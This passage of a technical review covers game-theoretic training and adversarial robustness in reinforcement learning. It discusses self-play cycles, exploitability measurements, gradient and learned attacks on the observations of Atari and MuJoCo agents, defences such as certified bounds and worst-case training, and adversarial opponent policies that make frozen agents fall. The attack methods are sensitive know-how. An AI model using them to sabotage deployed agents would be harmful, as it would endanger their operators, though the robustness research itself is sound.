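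The guarantees also hold only in two-player zero-sum games, as *A Generalized Training Approach for Multiagent Learning* (2019) notes. With three players, a policy that is part of an equilibrium can still lose if both opponents change their policies.

### Why self-play can go round in circles

Plain self-play is simpler than these methods because each new policy trains only against the previous one. In rock-paper-scissors, each policy then beats the one before it, but the program returns to its first policy after three rounds of training.

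Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, describe when this happens. Write $\phi(v,w)$ for the score of agent $v$ against agent $w$. A game is *transitive* if each agent has a rating $f$ and the score is the difference between ratings:

$$\phi(v,w) = f(v) - f(w)$$

In a transitive game, an agent that beats the latest opponent also beats all the earlier, weaker ones, so self-play makes steady progress. A game is cyclic if every agent's wins and losses cancel out across all opponents, as in rock-paper-scissors. Balduzzi and colleagues proved that any symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play can fail when the cyclic part is large.

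PSRO did much better than self-play in experiments on Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a limited number of troops among several battlefields, and on a continuous version of the game. In both games, almost any allocation loses to some other one. A variant of PSRO in which each agent trained against opponents it could already beat did better still, because its agents developed a wider range of strengths.

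Matches among a limited set of agents cannot rule out a cycle. For example, someone who had seen only rock and paper would conclude that paper was the better move.

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, give a more optimistic account of the games people actually play. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top whose height is skill and whose width is the amount of cycling. The top is narrow at the bottom, where players lose to nearly everyone, is widest at low to middling skill, and narrows again near perfect play. They examined nine games and found this shape. Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021), in *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, also found it in chess, with the most cycling at the most common ratings and less at high ones.

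Czarnecki and colleagues also proved that the wide part can be enormous. Go has a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, each of which beats the next. In their construction, players use their early moves to signal which strategy they are following, while either side can still win. A prearranged table then determines which of them loses on purpose. No serious player would do this, so these cycles are consistent with the idea that cycling disappears at high skill.

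If a game has this spinning-top shape, a training program needs enough variety among its policies to get past the middle of the top, and ordinary progress is enough after that. Czarnecki and colleagues show that training cannot get stuck in a cycle if each new policy beats every member of a large enough population. This helps explain why several successful game-playing programs trained against many past or parallel versions of themselves.

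The two accounts are compatible, since Balduzzi and colleagues allow for games that are mostly transitive. It is harder to say where on the spinning top a trained network belongs. A high rating shows that it beats the opponents it has met, not that it plays well in every position. Czarnecki and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning may find policies that beat their training opponents but are highly exploitable, and suggest that cycles may cause more trouble for algorithms than for people. KataGo, a superhuman Go program, has lost to attackers that are weak against other opponents, so even a very highly rated player can be part of a cycle.

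### Exact exploitability in small games

For a small enough game, a program can calculate exploitability exactly by checking every possible position, without relying on a trained attacker. Trained attackers can be unreliable even in fairly simple games. In *NashDreamer* (2026), some attackers in a 13-card bidding game had too little training to match the score of the policy they were meant to beat.

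Until recently, most exact results came from tiny games such as Leduc poker, which has 936 *information states*, the distinct combinations of what a player has seen and done. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) calculated exploitability in five games with between 6 million and 27 million information states. One was a bluffing game played with dice, and the other four were versions of tic-tac-toe and the connection game Hex on nine-cell boards, in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each calculation took less than two minutes.

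Exact calculations show that fictitious play can be much slower than *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), the standard method for solving poker. At every decision, CFR records how much better each alternative would have done, called its regret, and shifts towards the alternatives with the highest regret. After 512 iterations on the hardest version of hidden tic-tac-toe, fictitious play with exact best responses still had an exploitability of 0.287, while an improved version of CFR had reached 0.0005.

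The main experiment compared seven deep learning methods over 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each. Three were general-purpose policy-gradient methods: PPO, its variant PPG, and magnetic mirror descent (MMD). The others were game-theoretic methods, including NFSP, PSRO and ESCHER, a neural method based on CFR. The three policy-gradient methods did about equally well, and none of the others outperformed them. In the four board games, the median exploitability of PSRO across its settings was about 0.99 or 1, where 1 means that a best response wins every game from either side. PSRO occasionally found a perfect solution in one version of Hex, perhaps because the first player there can always win without randomizing its moves.

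MMD's update shows why a policy-gradient method might avoid the cycles of self-play:

$$\pi_{t+1} = \arg\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}[q(a)] - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \rho) - \tfrac{1}{\eta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi, \pi_t)$$

Here $q(a)$ is the value of an action, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term favours actions with high values. The second pulls the policy towards a fixed reference policy $\rho$, usually one that gives every action the same probability, and the third keeps each change to the policy small. PPO has counterparts to all three. Its bonus for randomness, or *entropy*, acts like the second term.

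This update converges to probabilities proportional to $e^{q(a)/\alpha}$ against the rock-heavy opponent when $\rho$ is the even mix. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the learner plays paper almost every time, earning 0.25 a round but losing 1 a round if the opponent switches to scissors. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it plays paper 73 percent of the time, rock 21 percent and scissors 6 percent, so it earns 0.17 a round and loses 0.52 after the switch. Rudolph and colleagues found that entropy settings between 0.05 and 0.2 worked best on average, while popular software libraries use between 0 and 0.01 by default. Earlier comparisons may therefore have understated PPO's performance.

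They are careful not to claim more than this, because four of the five games are similar, they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and exploitability was still falling for all the methods when training stopped. The short run probably hurt PSRO most, because it has to divide its steps among many separate best responses. The result is good evidence that a well-tuned simple method can compete with more elaborate ones when training is limited, but it does not establish which would do better with unlimited training.

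Fan and Farina (2026) improved on PPO by removing a source of noise, in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*. PPO estimates an action's value partly from what happens afterwards, which depends on the agent's own later random choices. In most single-agent tasks those choices become less random as training goes on, but in a game with hidden information good play stays random. Their method, VRPO, estimates a value for each possible later action and averages these values, instead of using only the action the agent chose. In three games, VRPO lowered exact exploitability by more than 15 percent compared with tuned versions of four other methods, and used about 5 percent more computation.

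### From tables to large networks

Policy-gradient methods now have some guarantees too. In *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence*, Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2024) proved that self-play with one such method in two-player zero-sum games approaches an equilibrium of a modified game, which includes a penalty like MMD's second term. The proof guarantees only that some policy produced during training will be close to that equilibrium, not necessarily the last one. Fan and Farina state that no general convergence theorem covers VRPO, PPO or multi-agent PPO when a neural network represents the policy.

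Replacing a table with a network can undo a guarantee even in a very small game. Deep CFR uses networks to approximate the regrets that CFR stores exactly in a table. In *BluffJAX* (2026), Deep CFR came close to a perfect solution of three-card Kuhn poker within 100 iterations, but it struggled in Leduc poker, which ordinary CFR solves easily.

Most of the theorems describe the limit of infinitely many iterations, and several require visits to every state. In the largest of Rudolph and colleagues' games, 10 million training steps can reach at most 37 percent of the 27 million information states. In the rest, the policy depends entirely on how well the network generalises. In Leduc poker, by contrast, an agent can visit every information state thousands of times, so success there is weak evidence of how well a method will handle unfamiliar positions.

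Ordinary opponents may rarely reach the positions a network handles badly, so those positions would hardly affect its average score. But an attacker can steer towards them in every game.

In games of realistic size, researchers mostly have to rely on matches to evaluate policies. Fan and Farina trained VRPO on two-player no-limit Texas hold'em for about 1.5 billion steps. Over a million hands, it beat Slumbot, a strong poker program, by an average of 0.033 big blinds a hand (the big blind is the larger of the two compulsory opening bets), with a margin of error of 0.019. VRPO did this without searching ahead during play, which is impressive for a policy-gradient method. However, Slumbot was not adapting to it, and VRPO's exploitability in this game is unknown.

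## Experiments that alter what the agent sees

Attacks on an agent's observations grew out of research on image classification, where a change too small for a person to notice can make a network mislabel a photograph.

### How small changes add up

A deep Q-network picks the action with the highest Q-value, so an attacker only has to change which action comes out on top. For an input $x$, let $D(x)$ be the Q-value of the best action minus that of a worse one. The gradient of $D$ measures how much this lead changes as each input number rises. The *fast gradient sign method* moves every number by the same small amount $\epsilon$, in whichever direction shrinks the lead:

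$$\tilde{x} = x - \epsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x)\big), \qquad D(x) - D(\tilde{x}) \approx \epsilon \sum_i \left|\frac{\partial D}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

The approximation holds if the network is close to linear over such a small range, which it often is.

The input to a DQN has 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. If the gradient has an average size of 0.01 and $\epsilon$ is 0.005, slightly more than one step of brightness on an ordinary screen, changing one number shifts the lead by about 0.00005, and changing all of them shifts it by about 1.4. In the Pong rally from the 2015 paper, "up" was worth about 1.6 more than "down" when the paddle was out of position. With gradients of this size, changing each number by just under 0.006 would reverse the choice.

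Random noise of the same size shifts the lead far less, because most of its effects cancel out. If all the gradients were equally large, random changes of plus or minus 0.005 would typically shift the lead by $\sqrt{28{,}224} \times 0.00005$, or 0.0084. The deliberate attack would shift it 168 times as much, so an agent that copes well with a noisy picture may still be easy to fool.

### The first attacks on Atari agents

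In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked agents trained with DQN, TRPO and A3C on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained five networks for each game and method, and attacked up to three of the best. A DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change to one pixel usually doesn't change its choice, and the gradient of the choice is zero. To get a usable gradient, they converted the Q-values into probabilities when computing the attack, and lowered the probability of the agent's preferred action.

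In many cases an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A change that small vanishes when a computer stores the image in the usual 8-bit format, whose brightness steps are about 0.004 apart, so an attacker would need access to the numbers after that conversion. Another version of the attack, which concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, did the most damage. In Pong, it drew a fake ball below the real one.

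DQN was generally the most vulnerable of the three methods. The attacks also worked without access to the target's weights, when Huang and colleagues computed changes that would fool one network and applied them to another. The damage was smaller when the two networks had started from different random weights, and smaller still when they had been trained with different algorithms, but it remained substantial in most games. The concentrated attack lost hardly any strength when transferred, perhaps because a fake ball misleads any network that tracks the ball.

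In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked only when the choice of action mattered, instead of changing every frame. Their program measured the gap between the probabilities of the agent's most and least preferred actions. For DQN, it converted Q-values to probabilities first. When the gap exceeded a threshold, the program tried to make the agent take its least preferred action. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far away, because a wrong move then makes no difference. It is large when the ball is about to reach the paddle. Across five Atari games, attacking about 25 percent of the steps did as much harm as attacking all of them.

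Lin and colleagues also steered agents towards states the attacker chose. A video-prediction network forecast the frames that would follow different sequences of actions, and a planner picked the sequence that ended closest to the target. The attack then altered the current frame so that the agent would take the first action in that sequence, and the planning was repeated after each step. For targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70 percent of the time in three of the five games. It worked less well in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and the network predicted them badly.

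### The state-adversarial decision process

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave these attacks a formal definition. A *state-adversarial Markov decision process* is an ordinary MDP with one addition, a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show when the true state is $s$. For images, $B(s)$ usually contains every image that differs from the true one by at most $\epsilon$ in each number. The attacker is a function $\nu$ that picks one member of the set, and the agent's expected return is

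$$V^{\pi,\nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^{\pi,\nu}(s') \Big]$$

The false state $\nu(s)$ appears only inside the policy. The reward and the next state still depend on the true state.

An ordinary MDP always has a policy that depends only on the current state and is best from every starting state, but such a policy may not exist when there is an attacker. Zhang and colleagues proved this using an example with three states and two actions, A and B. In state 1, only B earns a reward of 1, and it leads to state 2. In states 2 and 3, only A earns a reward of 1, and it moves the agent to the other of these two states. The wrong action earns nothing and leaves the agent where it is, except in state 3, where it sends the agent to state 1. The attacker can disguise any state as any other, and the discount factor is 0.99.

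| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action in each state, no attacker | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Same policy, worst attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss between A and B, worst attacker | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always A, worst attacker | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The coin toss does not depend on what the agent sees, so the attacker cannot influence it. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, the agent must always choose A, but then it earns nothing from state 1, where the coin toss earns 50. No policy that depends only on the current observation is therefore best from all three states. As in rock-paper-scissors, choosing at random can also be better than any fixed rule for responding to the observation.

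### Attacks that plan over a whole episode

The gradient-sign method alters one frame at a time to make the agent's preferred action less likely, without accounting for where the resulting mistake will lead. Suppose one false observation makes the agent lose 1 point immediately, while another has no immediate effect on its score but sends it down a corridor where it will lose 10. An attacker that minimises the immediate reward picks the first. Some attacks use a Q-function to estimate the long-term loss from each mistake, but the Q-function normally estimates what would happen if the attack stopped after the current step.

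Reinforcement learning can find attacks that take the whole episode into account. If the agent's policy is frozen, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP in which its actions are the false observations and its reward is the negative of the agent's. Finding a best response to a frozen opponent reduces to a single-agent problem in the same way. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained attacking networks with this method in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021). The method requires running the agent but not access to its weights or gradients.

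The first demonstration used a small grid and no neural network. The agent had an exact table of the best moves to a target, and the attacker could make it observe a neighbouring cell instead of its true one. The best attack repeatedly sent the agent into a trap. A better vision system could not have prevented this, because the agent read its false observations perfectly.

Later attackers are stronger still. The table below gives results from *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2026) for agents trained with ordinary PPO on two tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. The agents control a four-legged robot (Ant) and a two-legged one (HalfCheetah), and earn reward mainly for running forwards. They observe joint angles, speeds and similar numbers rather than pixels, and every attack had the same limit on how far it could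 change each number.

| Attack | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,381 | 5,048 |
| Random noise | 5,329 | 4,463 |
| Lowest estimated value, using a value network | 4,696 | 3,281 |
| Largest change in the agent's action | 1,768 | 918 |
| Lowest estimated value, using a Q-function learned for the attack | 1,097 | 1,049 |
| Learned attacker that chooses the false observation | −1,398 | −213 |
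| Learned attacker that chooses the action it wants the agent to take | −3,107 | −69 |

The learned attackers made the scores negative. In the 2021 experiments, Zhang and colleagues saw robots run backwards under a learned attack, whereas earlier attacks had only stopped them. The attacker in the last row, called PA-AD, chooses an action for the agent and then uses gradients to find a false observation that makes the agent take it. This makes the attacker's learning problem easier when an action consists of fewer numbers than an observation, but it requires access to the agent's network.

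When the attacker is fixed instead and the agent is learning, the problem is harder than an ordinary MDP because the agent never sees the true state. Memory can help because earlier observations and actions narrow down what the true state could be. Zhang and colleagues found in 2021 experiments that agents with memory could be more robust than those without it.

### Defences

The obvious defence, training the agent on frames altered by an attack, worked badly on Atari games, as the results below show. The alternatives fall into a few groups.

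*Smoothness penalties* discourage the policy from changing its action when the observation changes slightly. The justification is a bound that Zhang and colleagues proved in 2020:

$$\max_s \big[V^{\pi}(s) - V^{\pi,\nu^*}(s)\big] \le \alpha \max_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} D_{TV}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\, \pi(\cdot \mid \hat{s})\big)$$

The left side is the most that the strongest attacker, $\nu^*$, can reduce the agent's return. On the right side, $D_{TV}$ measures how far the action probabilities can shift, from 0 for no change to 1 for a complete change. The constant $\alpha$ is $2[1 + \gamma/(1-\gamma)^2]$ times the largest reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\alpha$ is 19,802, while the return can never exceed 100. The bound therefore guarantees nothing unless $D_{TV}$ is below about 0.005. It explains why smoothness should help, but the evidence that it does comes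 from experiments.

For a DQN, training searches $B(s)$ for the input that most favours an action other than the original best one. It penalises the network unless the original best action still has the highest estimated value on that input by a small margin. Zhang and colleagues called this method SA-DQN and the PPO version SA-PPO.

*Certified bounds* replace that search with a calculation that covers every allowed input. Suppose one unit of a network computes $2x - 3y$, and the attacker can move $x$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $y$ between 0.1 and 0.3. The output must lie between −0.1 and 0.9, or between 0 and 0.9 after the network replaces negative numbers with zero. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for every Q-value. If the lowest possible Q-value of the chosen action is above the highest possible value of every other action, no attack within the limit can change the choice. The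 ranges tend to widen with each layer because the calculation can combine extremes that never occur together. An action can therefore fail certification even when no attack exists.

RADIAL, a method from 2021, uses such bounds to train the agent to do well even when an attacker makes each good action as unlikely, and each bad action as likely, as the bounds allow.

*Worst-case value estimates* also take account of later steps. WocaR, from 2022, trains an extra network to predict the return under continuing attack:

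$$y = r + \gamma \min_{\hat{a} \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s', \hat{a})$$

Here $A_{\text{adv}}(s')$ is the set of actions the attacker could induce in the next state, calculated from the bounds. If the attacker could induce actions worth 5 or 1, the target uses 1. The policy learns to prefer actions with high worst-case values, and the smoothness penalty is weighted more heavily in states where a mistake would do more harm.

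*Alternating training* uses a learned attacker. ATLA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, trains an attacker against the current agent, then trains the agent against that attacker, and repeats. Training a second network greatly increases the computation required. A variant called PA-ATLA uses PA-AD attackers.

The 2020 paper by Zhang and colleagues gives Atari scores for several of these ideas. Each entry shows the score without an attack, then under attack. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 1/255, one step of brightness, and refined its change over ten gradient steps, or four in the imitation row.

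| Training | Pong | Freeway | Bank Heist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 21 → −21 | 34 → 0 | 1,308 → 56 |
| DQN with half its training frames attacked | 10 → −21 | 25 → 0 | 1,126 → 9 |
| Imitation learning with a certified defence | 20 → 18 | 33 → 33 | 239 → 191 |
| SA-DQN, searching for the worst input | 21 → 21 | 34 → 24 | 1,245 → 1,006 |
| SA-DQN, using bounds | 21 → 21 | 30 → 30 | 1,235 → 1,232 |

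Changing pixel brightness by one step made an agent that had played Pong perfectly lose every point. The version of SA-DQN that uses bounds prevented almost all of the damage, but scored four points lower in Freeway. Attacks using fifty gradient steps did no more harm to this version than attacks using ten.

The bounds certified every action that this agent took in Pong and Freeway, 98.4 percent in Bank Heist and 47.5 percent in the driving game Road Runner. The attack did not lower its Road Runner score either, so about half of its actions in that game were neither successfully attacked nor proven safe from attack. Because every action in Pong was certified, the scores of those games were guaranteed too. Elsewhere, a single changed action could lead to states that the calculation did not cover.

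These Atari results are strong evidence of robustness to attacks that work one frame at a time. The experiments did not include a learned attacker, which did far more damage than frame-by-frame attacks in the robot tasks.

### Ordinary return against worst-case return

Making an agent robust to attacks can reduce its performance when nobody is attacking, but it doesn't always. In the 2020 tests, SA-PPO scored 6,624 on a simulated humanoid without an attack, compared with 5,271 for ordinary PPO. Li and colleagues studied when robustness conflicts with performance in the absence of an attack.

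In theory, robustness to an attacker need not conflict with performance when there is no attacker. In the three-state example, the attacker could make the agent confuse states that required different actions. Li and colleagues rule this out by restricting $B(s)$ to false states with the same best action as the true state. An optimal robust policy then always exists, and it is also the best policy without an attacker. The restriction fits a one-step change in brightness, which never alters the right move in Pong, but not a fake ball, which can.

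Training directly against the strongest attacker produced robust but mediocre policies. The entries below show returns for the one-legged Hopper and the two-legged Walker2d, both without an attack and under the worst of six attacks. Li and colleagues trained 17 agents for each defence and reported the median.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 → 79 | 4,662 → 336 | 5,048 → −213 | 5,381 → −3,107 |
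| Against the strongest attacker | 2,101 → 1,001 | 2,095 → 1,270 | 1,412 → 1,079 | 1,709 → 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 → 1,286 | 4,875 → 997 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 5,367 → 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 → 993 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,358 → 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 → 1,171 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 4,069 → 1,830 |
| BARPO | 3,684 → 1,340 | 4,732 → 2,699 | 4,837 → 3,181 | 5,024 → 2,825 |

According to Li and colleagues, training against a strong attacker can get stuck at a poor policy because policy-gradient methods improve a policy in small steps. The attacker sharply lowers the return of fragile policies, including those that lie between a poor robust policy and a good one, so every small step away from the poor policy can make things worse. In a small example that the researchers could map completely, about a third of starting policies ended up at a poor solution.

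The BARPO method trains the agent against a weaker attacker, which maximises the change in the agent's action probabilities instead of minimising its return. It also keeps some of the ordinary training objective. BARPO had the best worst-case return on all four tasks, and without an attack it either beat ordinary PPO or came within 7 percent of it. But the strongest attack still reduced its return by between 34 and 64 percent.

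### How many attackers to test against

A learned attacker has its own settings, such as its learning rate and the length of its training. Poor settings make a weak attacker, and the agent it fails to beat will then look robust. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, September 2026) tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, compared with 30 to about 200 in most earlier work. The 2,328 were made up of 1,296 of the PA-AD type, 600 that chose false observations directly and 432 that relied on a learned Q-function.

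The researchers also tested whether the best settings for attacking one agent work against another. They trained PA-AD attackers with 432 combinations of settings against each of six defences and picked out the strongest 5 percent for each. The six lists had little in common, so the best settings for training an attacker depended on the agent. Old attacks failing on new targets can't explain this, because every attacker was trained from scratch against the agent it faced. The comparison covered only one type of attacker, on simulated robots, and may not hold for Atari agents.

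Trying more combinations makes a search less likely to miss a devastating attacker. If one combination in a hundred produces such an attacker, 30 combinations chosen at random will miss them all 74 percent of the time, and 200 will miss them all 13 percent of the time. When Andam and colleagues tried random searches of up to 56 combinations against one defence, the results approached those of the full search but never beat them.

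An agent's average return across attackers can hide failures against a few of them. In one comparison of five agents, the agent with the best mean and median return failed catastrophically against a few of the 432 attackers, while another agent had no such failures. Andam and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest return, or the average over the worst few percent of attackers. The share of attackers included can change the ranking. On Walker2d, their own method, Advis, beat the smoothness penalty when they averaged over the worst 2 percent or less, but lost to it when they included more.

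Advis uses games the agent has already played to estimate its return under attack. It calculates from certified bounds how much an attacker could change the probability of each action the agent took, then reweights the games to match. If an action had a probability of 0.5 and an attacker could lower it to 0.4, the weight is 0.8. Weights multiply over successive steps, so after ten such actions the game's weight is about 0.11. The weights would become useless over a long game, so Advis works with short stretches of play and raises the attack limit gradually during training. It needs no extra games or networks.

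Advis had the highest worst-case return on all three main tasks. On HalfCheetah it scored 4,781 without an attack and 4,111 under the worst one, only slightly ahead of RADIAL's 4,028 under its worst attack. On Walker2d, Advis scored 4,627 without an attack and 2,155 under the worst one, compared with 6,129 and 401 for the smoothness penalty. On Hopper, Advis had the lowest return of the six methods when there was no attack. The comparison did not include BARPO.

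The two 2026 studies disagree sharply about the older defences, even on the same task with the same attack limit:

| Defence on HalfCheetah | Li and colleagues | Andam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty (SA) | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,903 → 3,796 |
| RADIAL | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,054 → 4,028 |
| WocaR | 4,723 → 2,270 | 5,666 → −89 |

WocaR was the best of the three defences in one study and the worst in the other. The study where it came last used more attackers, which could explain why WocaR did worse there, but not why the other two defences did better. Andam and colleagues tuned each defence for robustness, while Li and colleagues reported a typical run of the official programs. Andam and colleagues also rewrote the programs, because the original SA code contained an error that later projects had copied and WocaR's published code left out part of the method. A robustness score therefore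 depends on the program and its tuning as well as on the idea behind the defence.

### Worst-case reasoning at decision time

The defences so far change how the agent trains, but the trained agent still acts on its observation as if it were true. *Pessimistic Q-learning*, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, also changes how the agent decides. The agent keeps a *belief*, the set of true states it could be in given everything it has seen and done. It finds each action's lowest Q-value over the belief, then takes the action whose lowest value is highest. Suppose "down" is worth 9 in one possible state and −10 in another, while "up" is worth 6 in the first and 5 in the second. The agent goes up, even if it appears to be in the state where "down" is better.

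The original method uses the worst-case rule both to choose actions and to set training targets. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, published in November, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (2026) separated the two uses. They trained one set of Q-values with worst-case targets and another with ordinary targets on data collected in a similar way, then tested both sets with both decision rules. The main test was a five-by-five grid where the agent loses 1 point per step, gains 10 for gold and loses 10 for a bomb. An attacker could show the agent a neighbouring cell instead of its true one, and games lasted at most 1,000 steps.

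| Training targets | Decision rule | No attacker | Attackers trained against this rule | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Q-learning, no attacks in training | Highest value | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Worst-case | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |
| Worst-case | Highest value | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Ordinary, attacks in training | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Ordinary, attacks in training | Highest value | 7 | −564 | −950 |

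These are averages over 500 training runs. The last column uses each run's lowest return across 21 learned attackers and the case with no attacker. The decision rule provided most of the protection. For the agent trained with worst-case targets, switching from the highest-value rule to the worst-case rule improved its worst result in 89.6 percent of runs. Worst-case training targets added a smaller gain, and training on attacked data with ordinary targets made little difference.

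The rule was very costly when nobody was attacking. The belief still contained between three and four possible cells on average, and one of them was often next to the bomb. The agent became so cautious that it reached the 1,000-step limit in about 70 percent of games. From the first two columns of numbers one can work out when this caution pays. Compared with ordinary Q-learning, the full method gains 177 points in a game with an attacker and loses 695 in a game without one, so attackers would have to be present in about four games out of five. (The first figure compares average returns against attackers trained for each agent.)

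The result depended on what the attackers could see as well as how many there were. The attackers that brought the agent's score down to −435 could see its belief. The same agent had averaged −159 against attackers that saw only the true cell, which made it look much more robust than it was.

Without an attacker, the defense lowered scores less in other environments. On a continuous version of the grid, the full method scored 3.7 without an attacker and 2.0 against one that searched for the worst observation, while ordinary Q-learning scored 4.1 and −20.8. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the researchers applied the worst-case rule to an ordinary network without retraining it. The agent kept its perfect score of 500 under random noise, while the same network scored 291 with the usual rule. But each decision took about 34 times as long, and the agent needed to know the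 exact physics to update its belief. The protection largely disappeared in a separate test with a larger attack limit. Venkatesh and colleagues did not test Atari games, where Sun and Zheng had earlier found only a modest drop in score without an attacker, from 21 to 19.9 in Pong and from 34 to 28.8 in Freeway.

### From edited pixels to real sensors

The main objection to this research is that a real opponent can rarely edit the numbers entering a network. Someone who can may have simpler ways to cause harm, such as replacing the agent's commands. Gleave and colleagues raised the objection when they argued for studying opponents who can only make legal moves.

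Researchers usually defend these experiments by arguing that an attacker can influence a sensor without breaking into the computer. Huang and colleagues suggested that paint on a road might confuse a car's lane-following policy, and Lin and colleagues gave the example of paint on a stop sign. Earlier work had shown that altered physical objects can fool image classifiers. Sensors also make errors without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a car that hits a wall because its GPS position is slightly wrong.

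The reply is right about the possibility, but it does not apply to every result. Paint cannot change with each frame, and it has to work from many angles and in different light. The weakest effective attacks on Atari agents made changes too small for a camera to record, so paint could not reproduce them. The attack that drew a fake ball is a better model of a physical attack, since it made a few large changes and worked on networks the attacker had never seen. Smoothness penalties and certified bounds with a limit of one brightness step offer no guarantee against changes that large.

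Results from worst-case attacks can greatly overstate the danger of natural sensor errors. Random noise within the attacker's limits reduced the ordinary Ant agent's return by about 1 percent, while the strongest attack drove it far below zero. But in CartPole, random noise alone reduced the ordinary agent's score by two-fifths. All of these experiments took place in simulators, so they measure how a policy responds to false observations, but not how hard it would be to produce those observations with a real camera.

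Even a perfect defence against edited pixels would leave an agent vulnerable to an opponent who only makes legal moves. A robustness certificate covers small changes to frames the agent has already seen, but an opponent can lead the agent into positions that look nothing like those frames without altering any pixels.

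## Experiments that train an opponent against a frozen agent

An opponent that cannot directly alter the agent's inputs can still influence them, because the agent observes the opponent's body or pieces. Gleave and colleagues tested whether this influence is enough to defeat a well-trained agent.

### A blocker that never stands up

Their victims were networks that OpenAI had released for two-player games between simulated robots. The victims had trained in pairs by self-play, each against randomly chosen old versions of its opponent, for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. A victim receives the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints and the positions of its opponent's joints, but no images.

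Gleave and colleagues froze each victim and trained adversaries against it with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3 percent of the number used to train the victim. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw, so its reward did not depend on playing in the usual way.

In the game You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. OpenAI's blocker won 47 percent of games against the runner. An adversarial blocker trained against the frozen runner won 86 percent. It dropped to the ground and stayed there in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. In a penalty shootout, the adversarial goalkeeper also stayed on the ground.

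In sumo, a player that falls over loses, so the adversary knelt in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 percent of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62 and 45 percent of games against two other victims, less often than ordinary opponents did.

### What made the runner fall

As a control, Gleave and colleagues tested opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1 percent of games in sumo and You Shall Not Pass, so an unfamiliar opponent is not enough to make a runner fall. They won between 30 and 50 percent in the penalty shootout, presumably because the kicker often misses anyway. The adversary's wins in that game are therefore weaker evidence of a successful attack.

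Another test replaced the runner's information about the blocker with a constant, a typical starting position. Neither blocker received any further training.

| Blocker's wins in You Shall Not Pass | Ordinary blocker | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Runner observes the blocker | 47% | 86% |
| Runner receives a constant instead | 78% | About 1% |

When the runner could not see its opponent, it did worse against an ordinary blocker but became almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore have been winning by affecting what the runner observed, not by getting in its way. Those observations were accurate, unlike the edited frames in the Atari attacks. More information never hurts an ideal decision-maker, which can ignore whatever doesn't help, but the runner had not learned to ignore an adversary lying on the floor.

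Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim is easier to attack when the opponent controls more of its input. In sumo between humanoid robots, 24 of the victim's input numbers describe the opponent's joints. In sumo between four-legged "ants", only 15 do, and the adversary won far less often. This result fits the hypothesis, but the comparison involves only two bodies, and a four-legged robot is also harder to topple.

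They also examined the victims' *activations*, the numbers that a network's internal units produce. They fitted a statistical model to a victim's activations against an ordinary opponent, then used it to measure how probable the victim's activations were against other opponents. The adversary caused the least probable activations. However, an opponent that moved at random caused activations almost as improbable and rarely won, so unusual activations do not explain why the victims lose to the adversary.

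### Retraining the runner

Gleave and colleagues then let the runner continue training against the adversary, which cut the adversary's win rate to about 10 percent. But a runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play against the ordinary blocker. Training against both opponents reduced this problem, though the ordinary blocker still won 57 percent of games, about ten points more than before the extra training.

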